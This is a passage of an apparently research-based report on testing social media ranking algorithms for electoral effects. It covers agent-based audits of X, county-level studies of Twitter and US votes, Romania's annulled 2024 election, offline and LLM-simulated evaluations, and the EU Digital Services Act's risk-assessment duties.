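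Agents also let researchers change one trait of a user, such as age, while keeping the others fixed, which is impossible with volunteers. For each persona, 20 accounts gave its true details, and three other groups of 20 each changed one detail: the date of birth, the name (to suggest the other sex), or the apparent location. GPT-4o played the same character in every group, so any systematic difference between the groups' feeds had to come from X's response to the changed detail.

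None of the changes had a statistically significant effect averaged over all personas, after correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant at the 5% level, when about 13 would be expected by chance. The researchers call the persona-level results exploratory because each estimate depends on groups of only 20 accounts.

Using agents is cheaper than recruiting people, which was a large expense for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Agents need only accounts, computing time and some way to avoid detection. Morosini and colleagues added human-like pauses and matched each account's internet address to its supposed home so that X would not suspend the account. X still locked some accounts temporarily, and a platform that recognised test accounts could in principle show them a different feed.

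It is less certain that agents are adequate substitutes for users. The prompt required GPT-4o to act on at least one in every five posts, whereas people in Epstein and colleagues' data liked, reposted or replied to about 3% of the posts they viewed. The figures are not strictly comparable, because opening the replies also counted as an action for the agents, but the agents were probably much more active than most users. They also could not write replies, so the audit could not test whether writing angry replies brings a user more provocative posts.

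GPT-4o may misjudge what a conservative pensioner or a young progressive would like. This error largely cancels out when the researchers compare accounts with the same persona, because those accounts all share it, but it remains in the amplification figures because X learned from the model's choices. All the accounts were also new, and X may treat them differently from accounts with years of activity.

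Morosini and colleagues propose that platforms run such agents in a closed copy of the system before releasing a change, or that regulators run a standard set of them. Audits would then no longer have to wait until voters had seen the new feed. Such a test could detect a partisan tilt or a rise in toxic posts, but it could not measure persuasion, because GPT-4o's opinions after three weeks of reading would reveal very little about how voters' opinions would change.

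## Studies that compare election results across places

Some researchers use official election results to study whether people voted differently in places with more users of a platform. These results cover everyone who voted, whereas audits record feeds and most experiments rely on volunteers' survey answers.

A simple comparison is misleading because people who use a platform differ from others in many ways. *Does Campaigning on Social Media Make a Difference?* (2017) studied British parliamentary candidates in 2015 and 2017. In the simplest comparison, candidates with a Twitter account won about 9 to 13 percentage points more of the vote than those without one. The advantage fell to between 1 and 2 points once the models accounted for other differences, such as campaign spending. Even this lower estimate may be too high if energetic candidates both tweet more and knock on more doors.

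Economists look for an accident, unrelated to politics, that led people in some places to adopt a platform earlier, or use it more, than people in others. They call this an instrument. If the accident could affect votes only by changing how many people used the platform, any difference in voting that it causes is an effect of the platform.

### Twitter and a festival in Texas

*The Effect of Social Media on Elections* (Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) uses chance differences in where Twitter gained early users to estimate its effect on American elections in 3,065 counties. Few people used Twitter in its first year. In March 2007 the company put up screens in the hallways of South by Southwest, a music, film and technology festival in Austin, and let visitors sign up by text message. Twitter's monthly growth rate quadrupled. A network is more useful when friends and neighbours are on it,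 so places that gained a few extra users that month still had more users years later.

The researchers could not get a list of festival visitors, so they counted how many of the festival's Twitter followers in each county had joined Twitter in March 2007. Counties with many such followers might be more interested in technology, so the researchers held constant the number of followers who had joined in 2006, before the festival. The two groups had similar names, profile descriptions and political leanings, but only the number who joined in March 2007 predicted how many people in a county would use Twitter later.

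The estimate for 2016 takes three steps:

1. A county with 10% more March 2007 followers had about 5.2% more Twitter users in 2014–15.
2. Such a county also gave Donald Trump about 0.11 percentage points less of the two-party vote.
3. Dividing 0.11 by 0.52 gives the effect of 10% more Twitter users, a loss of about 0.21 points for Trump.

The link between the festival and later Twitter use has independent support. *Social media and suicide* (2024) used the festival to study a different question and also found that it strongly predicted how many people used Twitter. The link to votes needs more support, because the counties might have turned against Trump anyway.

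### Checks on earlier elections

If the counties identified through the festival simply lean Democratic, they should have done so before Twitter existed. The table gives the estimated change in the Republican share for counties with 10% more Twitter users in 2014–15, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Presidential election | Change in Republican share (points) | Interval |
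|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −0.05 | −0.13 to 0.03 |
| 2004 | −0.09 | −0.21 to 0.03 |
| 2008 | −0.11 | −0.29 to 0.07 |
| 2012 | −0.07 | −0.23 to 0.09 |
| 2016 | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.05 |
| 2020 | −0.20 | −0.38 to −0.02 |

None of the four earlier estimates is statistically significant, and Fujiwara and colleagues found no link in elections going back to 1924. But all four have the same sign as the later estimates, so a slight Democratic lean may already have existed. When the researchers measured the change in each county's vote since 2000, which removes any constant lean, the estimate for 2016 fell only to 0.17 points.

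They also repeated the exercise with five other festivals, including one in Austin. The number of followers who had joined Twitter in the month of those festivals predicted neither later Twitter use nor votes. To check whether the festival counties just disliked populists, the researchers looked at votes for Ross Perot, a billionaire who ran as an outsider in 1992 and 1996, and found no sign that they did.

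The estimate depends on what the model holds constant. With the fewest controls, a 10% increase in Twitter users is estimated to lower Trump's vote share by 0.72 points. With the full set, which covers population, education, trade with China and the 1996 vote, the estimate is 0.21 points. Measured differences between counties explained much of the original gap, so unmeasured ones might explain the rest. To reduce the effect to zero, they would have to matter seven times as much as the added controls by one standard method, but only 1.7 times as much by an older one. The comparison is also narrow. Of the 3,065 counties, only 155 had any followers from March 2007, the month of the festival, and only 20 had earlier followers but none from that month.

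### Who changed their vote

A large national survey gives some idea of which voters Twitter influenced. The table shows how having 10% more Twitter users in a county changed a respondent's chance of voting for Trump rather than Hillary Clinton in 2016.

| Respondents | Number | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrats | 44,241 | +0.01 |
| Moderate Democrats | 30,745 | −0.14 |
| Independents | 13,625 | −0.73 |
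| Moderate Republicans | 27,865 | −0.06 |
| Strong Republicans | 28,559 | −0.01 |
| Everyone | 146,579 | −0.49 |

Of the five groups, only independents showed a significant change. This is consistent with persuasion, because people without a firm party loyalty are the easiest to persuade.

However, the five groups' changes, weighted by number of respondents, average about −0.11 points, less than a quarter of the figure for everyone. Most of the overall effect must therefore arise because counties with more Twitter users had fewer Republicans or more Democrats. Twitter may have changed which party people identified with, or the counties may have differed already. Because party loyalty could itself respond to Twitter, Fujiwara and colleagues also divided counties by their voting record. In 2016 the effect appeared only in counties that had switched between the parties at some point from 2000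 to 2012, which supports the persuasion account without relying on the party people say they belong to.

The effect also seems specific to Trump. Republican candidates for Congress lost no measurable support in the same elections, although those estimates are less precise. In the 2016 Republican primaries, a 10% increase in Twitter users lowered Trump's vote share by 0.44 percentage points and raised John Kasich's by 0.25. Kasich was the most moderate of the main candidates. Tweets that mentioned Trump were 70% more likely to lean Democratic than Republican. The researchers suggest that criticism in these tweets, Trump's own tweets, or both put off moderates.

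To compare Twitter with other media, they calculated a persuasion rate, which scales the effect by how many people a medium reaches and how many of them it could still persuade:

persuasion rate ≈ (effect × turnout) ÷ (share of adults on Twitter × (1 − Trump's share))

For 2016, this rate is (0.021 × 0.55) ÷ (0.25 × 0.54), or 8.6%. Estimates for Fox News, which shifted votes toward Republicans, range from about 12% to 58%. The Twitter figure also includes people who never used Twitter but heard about its content from someone who did. If each user had a 30% chance of passing the content on to one other voter, the rate per person would be 8.6 ÷ 1.3, or 6.6%.

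### Results that point the other way

Fujiwara and colleagues cite an unpublished 2019 study by Rotesi that found the opposite. It relied on a different chance event. When a basketball player with a Twitter account moved to a new team, more people in the area joined Twitter. The study estimated that social media lowered the Democratic vote share in the presidential elections from 2008 to 2016. Rotesi reported one estimate for all three elections, so readers can't check whether the areas already voted differently before Twitter. The festival study includes that check and deserves more weight. But basketball fans and festival visitors may have brought different people onto the platform, so both estimates could be right for the places they describe.

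Campaigning on Facebook seems to have helped Trump in 2016. Liberini, Redoano and colleagues (2025) found in *Politics in the facebook era* that micro-targeted advertisements, which campaigns aim at narrow groups of users, made Democrats less likely to vote for their party's candidate and made Republicans and residents of swing states more likely to switch to Trump. This is compatible with the Twitter result, because a paid campaign on one platform can help a candidate whom ordinary conversation on another hurts. It is harder to reconcile with the 2020 experiment that removed political advertisements and detected no effect, though that experiment could not rule out an effect large enough to decide a close state.

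### The platform and its ranking algorithm

All these studies of access estimate what happens when more people use a platform. None estimates the effect of the platform's ranking algorithm, which is what a launch test needs to measure.

The festival study cannot show whether Twitter's ranked feed turned voters against Trump, because the feed reached every county at the same time. The study finds no clear effect in 2012, when every user had a chronological feed, and a clear effect in 2016 and 2020, when most had a ranked one. But 2016 was also the first year Trump ran, and the study finds no effect on other Republicans, which suggests that the change came from his candidacy.

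The result is a poor guide to X today because it comes from a time when most political content on the platform leaned left. In the 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's algorithm moved new users' opinions to the right. A platform's presence could help one party while a change to its algorithm helps the other.

Unlike ordinary A/B tests, comparisons between places include spillover between neighbours, but they miss anything that reaches the whole country at once. If Trump's tweets shaped national television coverage, voters in every county saw that coverage, so comparing counties would not reveal its effect. For this reason, Fujiwara and colleagues say they cannot estimate Twitter's national effect.

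### Changing one place at a time

A company could apply the same design to ranking by launching a new algorithm in some regions before others and comparing their results in the next election. *Internet and voting in the social media era* (2020) used the staggered rollout of a broadband programme in the Italian province of Trento and found that access raised turnout in parliamentary elections. Parties' vote shares also shifted, but probably only temporarily. A company that measured only one election after a launch could therefore mistake a temporary effect for a lasting one.

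Before Mexico's 2018 municipal elections, researchers bought non-partisan Facebook advertisements in randomly chosen places. The advertisements told citizens how much irregular spending auditors had found in their municipality. According to J-PAL's *Impacts of Nonpartisan Political Information on Electoral Accountability in Mexico*, governing parties with negligible irregularities gained 6 to 7 percentage points in the targeted areas.

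The researchers also varied the share of each municipality's voters they targeted. EGAP's *How non-partisan social media ad campaigns can improve electoral accountability* reports a gain of 7.9 points in targeted areas where the campaign aimed at 80% of voters, but only 2.2 points where it aimed at 20%. The advertisements were the same, so the difference probably comes from people discussing what they had seen. A trial on 20% of voters would have understated the larger campaign's effect by a factor of more than three, and companies typically test new feeds on 1% of users or fewer.

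These advertisements were about little-known local governments, so the size of their effect is weak evidence about a national contest or a change in ranking. The same design could still be used to test a ranking algorithm. This would create a political problem, since candidates in the regions that got the new algorithm could complain that the company had experimented on their election. The test also cannot finish before polling day, so it can guide a staged launch but not the decision to begin one.

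### From a feed effect to an election margin

Once researchers know how many votes a feed changes, the effect on the result is simple to calculate:

change in margin = 2 × share of voters on the platform × net share of them who switch

If 20% of voters use a platform and 2% of them switch from candidate A to candidate B, 0.4% of all voters switch. The margin moves by 0.8 points, because each switch takes a vote from A and gives one to B. If the same people stay at home instead, the margin moves by only about 0.4 points, because A loses votes but B gains none. The 2% has to be a net figure, so it could also result from 3% switching to B and 1% switching to A.

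Fujiwara and colleagues calculate that 30% more Twitter users would have lowered Trump's 2016 vote share by 0.63 points. The margin would have moved by twice as much, about 1.3 points, which is more than his lead in Michigan, Wisconsin or Pennsylvania. Clinton would have become president if she had won all three.

Measured shifts in opinion do not belong in this formula, because a move along a scale of opinions is not the same as a change of vote. For example, Gauthier and colleagues found that people who started using X's algorithm shifted 0.12 SD to the right. Votes have an SD of about 0.5 in an even race, so multiplying the two figures would wrongly imply that 6% of users would switch their vote. With 20% of voters on the platform, that would move the margin by 2.4 points.

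Suppose 1,000 users each have a position from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative) and vote for B if they are above 50. A new feed moves everyone 2 points to the right. Only people who started between 48 and 50 change their vote. If there are 20 of them, 2% of users switch, and the margin moves by 0.8 points. A more divided electorate might have only 3 people in that range, and the margin would move by 0.12 points, even though the average opinion changed by the same amount.

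Voters weigh candidates and parties as well as issues, and an opinion that shifts in July may shift back by November. Researchers who want to know about votes have to measure them directly, because estimates based on opinions can be too high or too low. In the Facebook deactivation experiment, the estimated change in votes was about three times what the change in opinions of Trump implied.

### Romania's annulled election

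On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. He had averaged about 5% in the polls, according to OSW (2024), a Polish research institute. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. The Washington Examiner's *Romania makes history overturning election due to allegations of foreign interference online* calls Romania the first country to overturn a result over alleged foreign meddling through social media. TikTok was the main platform involved.

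The court relied on notes from the interior ministry and the intelligence services, which President Klaus Iohannis had declassified on 4 December. According to *Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025), the court found that Georgescu's online promotion lacked the labels that electoral law requires and misused the platforms' algorithms, and that he received preferential treatment on social media. He had also declared zero campaign spending, which the notes contradicted. The court concluded that all this had misled voters and distorted their choice.

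The missing labels and the spending declaration are breaches that officials can check against documents. The claim about algorithms is harder to assess because it rests on intelligence summaries rather than on a test of how TikTok ranked the posts. As Dobrescu describes it, the judgment contains no estimate of how many votes the promotion moved and no finding on whether Georgescu would have missed the run-off without it.

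His jump from 5% in the polls to first place doesn't show that number, because the polls may have missed his supporters, and voters may have turned to him late for other reasons. The court also had no comparison, like the one between American counties, of similar places whose exposure to the campaign differed for reasons unrelated to politics.

A court can annul an election because the process broke the law, so it does not necessarily need such proof. But the lack of an estimate left the decision open to criticism from several sides. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) called the decision extreme and noted that the same court had declined to annul the first round four days earlier. Elena Lasconi, the liberal who was due to face Georgescu in the run-off, said the court was trampling on democracy.

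Two years later, the grounds for the annulment are still in dispute. President Nicușor Dan said on 27 November 2026 that the election was annulled because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Popescu 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). On 3 December he said that Georgescu did have connections with Russia and had benefited from a Russian disinformation campaign (Antipa 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre alegerile din 2024*). An official report is to give the details (Ionescu and Dinu 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). Evidence of Russian links would help establish who was behind the promotion, but it would not show how many Romanians voted differently because of it.

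## Simulations and tests on stored data

A company can test a new ranking algorithm without showing it to anyone by running it on stored records of past posts and reactions, or on a simulated platform where language models play the users. Both methods are faster than experiments on real users and put no voters at risk, so a company can use them first in any check before a launch. They are much better at predicting what an algorithm would show people than how people would respond.

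### Replaying past feeds

Engineers call a test on stored data an offline evaluation. According to the survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), offline evaluation has become the dominant method in recommender research, partly because other teams can repeat a test on the same data.

In a typical replay, the tester picks a date and gives the candidate algorithm a record of what each user did before that date. The algorithm then ranks the posts each user saw afterwards, and the tester checks whether it ranked the posts they clicked above the ones they ignored. The usual score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen clicked post ranks above a randomly chosen ignored one. Suppose a user saw four posts and clicked only the one the algorithm ranked second. That post is above two of the three ignored ones, so the AUC is 0.67.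 A random order scores 0.5 on average.

A model's AUC can rise because the model predicts more accurately which users will open a post that mocks their party. A higher AUC is therefore not evidence that the new feed would be better for an election.

The logs also reflect the old algorithm's choices, which testers can partly correct for by giving each logged reaction a weight:

weight = probability that the new algorithm shows the post ÷ probability that the old one showed it

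If the old algorithm showed a post to 10% of suitable users and the new one would show it to 50%, each logged click counts five times. This correction fails for posts that the old algorithm never showed, and it is very imprecise for posts that it rarely showed. It also works only if the old algorithm made some choices at random. X's occasional boost for little-known authors may supply some suitable data, but the scores determine most of a ranked feed.

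These problems matter much less if the tester only wants to know what the feed would contain. A tester can measure how often each party's posts would reach the top 20 with the available posts, the users' histories and the two algorithms, without any reactions to the new feed. A company could replay the last weeks of a past campaign and calculate each party's amplification before launch. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti applied the same principle by ranking stored French tweets in two ways. Such tests use posts that people wrote for the old algorithm, so they can't show whether politicians would write differently for the new one.

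### Comparing the whole mixture

Amplification describes one party or post at a time. Researchers who study news recommenders also compare the mix of topics or viewpoints in a whole list with a reference mix. The best-known method is RADio*, by Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues. It builds on *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), which derived five measures from theories of democracy.

| Measure | What it compares |
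|---|---|
| Calibration | The topics or difficulty of a user's list with what that user has read before |
| Fragmentation | One user's list with other users' lists |
| Activation | The emotional intensity of the list with that of all available items |
| Representation | The parties or viewpoints in the list with those in all available items |
| Alternative voices | The presence of minority groups in the list with their presence in all available items |

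Items near the top count for more, because people are less likely to see items further down. Let P(x) be category x's share of the list after this weighting, Q(x) its share of the reference, and M(x) the average of the two. The difference between the mixtures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)]

D is 0 if the mixtures are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

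Suppose the available posts come equally from parties A and B, and a feed shows posts in the order A, A, B, B. Without weighting, each party has half the feed and D is 0. If the posts have weights of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼, in that order, A has 72% of the weighted feed and D is 0.037. A feed with only A's posts would have a D of 0.31.

The order B, B, A, A also scores 0.037. The formula measures how far a feed is from the reference but not which party benefits, so an electoral test would also need each party's share.

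*Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) points out that a high score is not inherently good or bad. Someone who wants a feed to mirror the public debate would prefer low divergence on representation, while someone who wants more room for small parties might prefer high divergence. In *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025) used their dataset's own mixture as the reference and acknowledged that equal shares might suit other purposes better. The choice of reference is as contested as the choice of baseline for amplification.

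### Adding political labels and civic values

Stored articles and posts rarely come with labels for party or viewpoint. *Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces free software that adds them. The software finds the names of politicians and parties in a text, looks them up in the public database Wikidata, and marks each party as governing, opposition or other. It then ranks the articles, can reorder them towards a chosen mix, and calculates the RADio measures.

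In their trials, Heitz and colleagues aimed for lists of 20 articles in which 15% mentioned governing parties, 15% opposition parties, 15% both, 15% other parties and 40% none. On data from the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet, a standard neural recommender scored 0.362 for representation. Rearranging the articles made the lists match the intended party mixture and raised the score to 0.544. A company could therefore use such software to enforce a party balance as well as measure it.

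A random selection of articles scored 0.366, slightly more than the neural recommender. Short lists differ from the full pool by chance, which probably explains most of that score. Testers should therefore compare a feed's score with that of a random list rather than with zero.

Fitting the party mixture did not always make click predictions worse. *D-RDW* (2025) describes an algorithm that builds the target mixture into its recommendations. On the Danish data, the algorithm had an AUC of 0.554 and the neural recommender had 0.549. On American data from Microsoft's MSN News site, the algorithm scored 0.511, barely better than chance, while the neural recommender scored 0.626.

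Heitz and colleagues switched off the weighting by rank, as did *Democratizing News Recommenders*. Tests of social media feeds should keep this weighting, because users read only the top of a very long list. The original RADio software was slow and hard to reuse, and its developers later released a simplified version, *RADio-* (2024).

Party labels do not show whether an article is worth reading. Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, propose asking a representative sample of Australians to rate articles from one month of News.com.au by how important they are to society and to the raters themselves. A model would then learn to predict the ratings of other articles from features of their headlines, such as emotional tone and how often people look up the named individuals on Wikipedia.

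The proposal would give a recommender a target other than clicks, and it could keep the preferences of different groups separate instead of averaging them. But Meese and Herbertson had not yet run the survey, and they say the method will not work as a benchmark because it does not transfer directly to the datasets other researchers use. Headlines are also weak evidence of an article's value, and a false story can have the same tone and famous names as a true one.

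### What public datasets lack

Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) examined 171 technical papers that built and tested news recommenders between 2022 and 2024. MIND, the dataset from MSN News, appeared in 98 of them. The table shows the four main public datasets.

| Dataset | Source | Period | Information about users besides their clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | MSN News, United States | October–November 2019 | None |
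| Adressa | Local newspaper, Norway | January–March 2017 | City, device |
| Globo | National news site, Brazil | October 2017 | Region, device |
| EB-NeRD | Ekstra Bladet, Denmark | April–June 2023 | Postcode; gender for 7% and age for 3% |

None of the four datasets labels the viewpoints in its articles, and only EB-NeRD includes the articles' full text, which software could use to infer them. MIND puts all political news in one category, so a tester cannot directly distinguish a preference for Democrats from a preference for Republicans. About 70% of MIND's articles are not news.

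No dataset covers a major election either. Ekstra Bladet chose weeks without one because elections could cause untypical behaviour, which is the behaviour that matters most in an electoral test. An earlier study found that the newspaper's recommender increased the amount of soft news people read during a Danish election.

These are also news sites, so their records contain no replies, reposts or follow networks. Twitter and Facebook log all of these, including during election campaigns. The lack of such data mainly affects outsiders who want to repeat a company's test.

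A company would still have to label its posts, and labelling software can fail in a new country. Dattawad and colleagues used a classifier to identify how a story frames an issue, and it was right for 67% of American articles but only 53% of Portuguese-language ones. A global platform would need to check its labels separately for each election.

### One round on a simulated platform

Replay holds users' past behaviour fixed. In a simulation, users respond to the new feed, and their responses change what the algorithm does next. The details vary, but one round can include these steps:

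1. **Profile.** A language model turns a real user's posts into a short description of the person's likely identity, interests, writing style and habits. Another copy of the model, or a different one, will act as that person.
2. **Feed.** The ranking algorithm chooses posts for each agent from accounts it follows and from the rest of the simulated platform.
3. **Reaction.** The model reads the posts in character and decides whether to like, repost, reply or do nothing.
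4. **New posts.** Whatever the agents write joins the supply, so other agents can see it in the next round.
5. **Following.** Agents follow or unfollow accounts, which changes their later feeds.
6. **Retraining.** The ranking algorithm learns from the new reactions, and the next round begins.

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran two simulations, one with 5,000 agents and the other with 20,000. The agents chose from lists of Amazon products for 15 rounds, and the researchers retrained the recommenders after each round. Recommenders that generate a product's code piece by piece generally narrowed the agents' choices less than older models did. Shopping is a poor guide to politics, but the study shows how a test can follow an algorithm through many rounds of feedback, which is impossible with fixed logs.

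In principle, simulations could answer Clementson's objection that experiments on readers miss changes in what people write, but the simulated agents would need a reason to adapt. For example, a simulated politician who never learns which posts spread has no incentive to attack opponents more often.

### Three tests of political feeds

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) based the agents in *PolicySim* on 924 Twitter users interested in politics. They trained a small language model on what such users had posted and done. They then gave the agents ten news items about abortion from June 2022, after the US Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. A language model rated each agent's stance on anti-abortion laws from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour).

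The PolicySim ranking algorithm received a reward when agents with opposing views interacted without toxic language, and it adjusted its recommendations to increase that reward. The table compares it with the original feed and two standard learning methods.

| Algorithm | Interactions between opposing sides | Toxicity (0 to 1) | Average stance | SD of stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 0.056 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
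| Epsilon-greedy | 14% | 0.043 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| UCB | 50% | 0.063 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| PolicySim | 56% | 0.039 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

PolicySim met the goals Huang and colleagues had set, increasing contact between the sides and reducing toxicity. But its average stance was 0.36 points further towards anti-abortion laws than the original feed's. Before an election, that would be the most worrying result in the table. The paper does not discuss it, and reports that the spread of opinion fell, although the figure rose from 0.47 to 0.48. The shift could be due to chance, since the paper gives no margins of error, or to a bias in the language model.

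In a second test, a fifth of the agents began by posting a misleading claim about gun registration. The share of misinformed agents reached 40% with the original feed and 24% when the algorithm controlled how widely each agent's posts spread.

Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, compared two recommendation methods. One suggested new connections, which the agents always accepted. The other showed each post to four extra agents without connecting them to its author. For both methods, the researchers chose the agents either by shared connections alone or by a mix of shared connections and similar opinions.

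The simulation had 100 agents, with five connections each on average, who discussed remote work for 200 steps. The researchers ran it ten times and measured polarization as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. Without recommendations, polarization ended at 0.64. Recommendations raised it by between 0.05 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.095) and 0.12 (0.044 to 0.206).

Part of that increase came from the larger number of messages rather than the choice of recipients. The new connections, for example, increased the number of messages from about 250 to 450. When the researchers compared runs after equal numbers of messages, the increases shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. These smaller figures are more relevant to a launch, because a platform that changes its ranking algorithm does not usually double the number of posts people read.

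*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested six reforms on a simple simulated platform where agents could post, repost and follow each other. Without the reforms, partisan echo chambers formed, a small elite gained most of the influence, and polarized voices got extra attention. The reforms, which included a chronological feed and an algorithm that favours posts with appeal across party lines, brought only modest improvements, and some made certain problems worse. If real platforms work the same way, changing the ranking alone may achieve little, because reposting and following would recreate the problems.

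### Whether the agents behave like people

Huang and colleagues compared their agents with real users most directly. The agents chose the same action as the real user 65.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the same language model without the agents' training and 36.1% for random choice. This is a moderate gain in imitating single actions, and small errors could add up over many rounds.

They did not check the movement of opinion in the same way. The average stance fell and then rose, which they said matched the path they expected, but they did not compare it with opinion polls. The language model dates from 2024, so its training data probably included accounts of how Americans had reacted to the ruling. The follow network was also very sparse, with 302 links among 924 agents, about one for every three agents.

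A common worry is that language models are too agreeable, which would make a simulated feed look less divisive than a real one. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found mixed results. When they started two groups of 20 agents at opposite extremes, polarization fell over 100 steps, but agents at the ends of a scale can only move inwards, so the setup itself caused some of that fall. In the main runs, moderate opinions became rarer. After reading a message from the other side, agents moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the model.

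The models were also biased. On average, across many combinations of opinions, each message moved GPT-4.1-mini's agents 0.022 points in favour of remote work and DeepSeek's agents 0.029 points against it. An agent received about 10 messages in a run without recommendations and about 18 with them. If the average applied to every message, GPT-4.1-mini's agents would drift by 0.22 and 0.40 points respectively. A tester could mistake the difference for an effect of the algorithm, and on a party political question it would look like a partisan tilt.

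A simulation's conclusion can depend on small details of its set-up. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a ranked feed makes agents more active than a chronological one. With a limit of 12 actions per round, there was no meaningful difference, because nearly every agent reached the limit. With a limit of 20, agents took 16.9 actions with one ranked feed and 15.6 with the chronological one.

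Each agent had only ten posts to read, so 16 actions was implausible. The researchers rewrote the instructions to encourage realistic behaviour, and under the strictest instructions activity fell to about two actions. The differences between feeds then shrank or disappeared. A company testing a ranking algorithm could therefore make its effects appear or largely disappear by changing the instructions to its simulated users.

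Sarangi and colleagues also reproduced an earlier simulation of echo chambers. In an extended version with GPT-4o-mini, neighbouring agents ended up with similar opinions (a correlation of 0.41). With the smaller model Qwen3.5-4B, the correlation was −0.11, so no echo chamber formed. Reproducing a simulation shows that its software works as described, but not that people behave like the agents.

Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, warns that language models struggle with situations very different from their training data, such as the outcome of a new policy. A new ranking algorithm may be another. A stronger check would be to simulate a change whose effect on real people is known. For instance, Gauthier and colleagues found that joining X's algorithm moved opinions to the right, and that leaving it did not move them back. A simulation that reproduced both results without tuning would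 deserve more trust, provided the language model had not already read the study. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tried such a check.

### Which properties these tests can cover

| Property | Replay on stored posts | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of parties | Usable: compare each party's reach under the old and new algorithms | Unreliable, because the language model may have its own leaning |
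| Turnout | Can count election posts and reminders in each group's feed, but not votes | Not usable |
| Hostility between parties | Can measure hostile posts in the feed, but not feelings | Can suggest risks, but not their size |
| Accurate voting information | Usable for false claims already identified, but misses later reshares | Can explore how a claim might spread |
| Agreement with users' values | Usable if the same users have answered a survey | Not a substitute for asking people |
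| Resistance to manipulation | Usable: add fake likes to stored posts and measure the change in reach | Can explore attacks that develop over several rounds |
| Covert intervention by the owner | Usable: change the author's name and compare scores | Adds little |

Replay can already justify stopping a launch in some cases. If a new algorithm doubles one party's reach on the posts of a past campaign, or puts a known false voting instruction at the top of many feeds, the company can see the problem without knowing how posts persuade voters. A replay that finds no problem is less conclusive, because the next campaign will have different candidates and posts.

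Simulations are better suited to finding things to measure in a later experiment on people. If the agents become more hostile to the other party with several language models and several sets of instructions, the company has reason to survey real users about that party before a wider release. The company learns little if hostility stays flat, because the agents might have missed a real effect.

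## Legal duties to assess an algorithm before launch

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to run tests like these. The main exception is in the European Union, where the law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their ranking algorithms create, including risks to elections, sometimes before launch. A British rule covers live tests of ranking algorithms, but only for illegal content. In the United States, the Constitution protects many of a platform's choices about what to show.

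### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These include Facebook and X. The European Commission, the EU's executive, shares enforcement with national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026).

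Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires these platforms to assess the "systemic risks" from the design, functioning or use of their services, explicitly including algorithms. They must do this at least once a year, and also "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. Each assessment must be specific to the service and consider how severe and probable each risk is.

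The DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* notes that the listed risks include illegal content, damage to civic discourse and elections, and harm to people's physical or mental wellbeing. The list also covers fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and media pluralism. A platform therefore has to consider how its feed might affect an election and how correcting the feed might affect political speech.

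Article 35 then requires the platform to reduce the risks, for instance by adjusting its recommender system. At least once a year, an independent organisation audits the platform's compliance. The platform must send the audit report to its national coordinator and the European Commission without undue delay, according to a Commission summary.

*VLOP obligations*, a guide to the Act, explains that researchers who study systemic risks can apply through a coordinator for access to a platform's data. With the right data, they could repeat Twitter's 2020 study of political amplification without depending on the company's goodwill. Even access to public data has caused disputes. CDE Almería (2026), a Spanish documentation centre on the EU, reports that the Commission reached preliminary conclusions about such access in its TikTok investigation in October 2025.

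Very large platforms must also offer a recommender that does not use profiling, according to a European Parliament summary. Auditors could use the resulting feed as a baseline for measuring amplification. It need not be chronological, though, so they would first have to find out how the platform orders it.

### What the law leaves open

Article 34 of the DSA does not specify which measure of electoral risk a platform should use, which baseline to compare against, or how large an effect is too large. One company could calculate each party's amplification, and another could count the fake accounts it had removed and rate the remaining risk as low. In the German test on X, the feed's treatment of the BSW looked fair by one baseline and extremely unfair by two others. The platform makes these choices first, and regulators can challenge them afterwards.

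The Act doesn't define a "critical impact" either. Replacing an entire ranking model would probably qualify, but a company could describe new weights as an adjustment to an existing function. A rule that covered new features but not new weights would not have applied to Facebook's 2018 change, which consisted largely of new weights. Party staff in several countries later said that change had pushed them towards attacks.

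The Commission's summary describes the duty more broadly than the Act does. It refers to new functionalities "likely to have an impact" on the risks, omitting the Act's requirement that the impact be "critical". Read literally, the summary's wording would cover many more launches, but only the Act binds the companies.

It is also unclear what counts as harm to civic discourse. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that the consensus on disinformation as a key risk came from years of discussion among experts, and that the law's wording does not require this view. Researchers still disagree about how common false information is and whether it changes political views. The experiments on Facebook and X give both sides some support.

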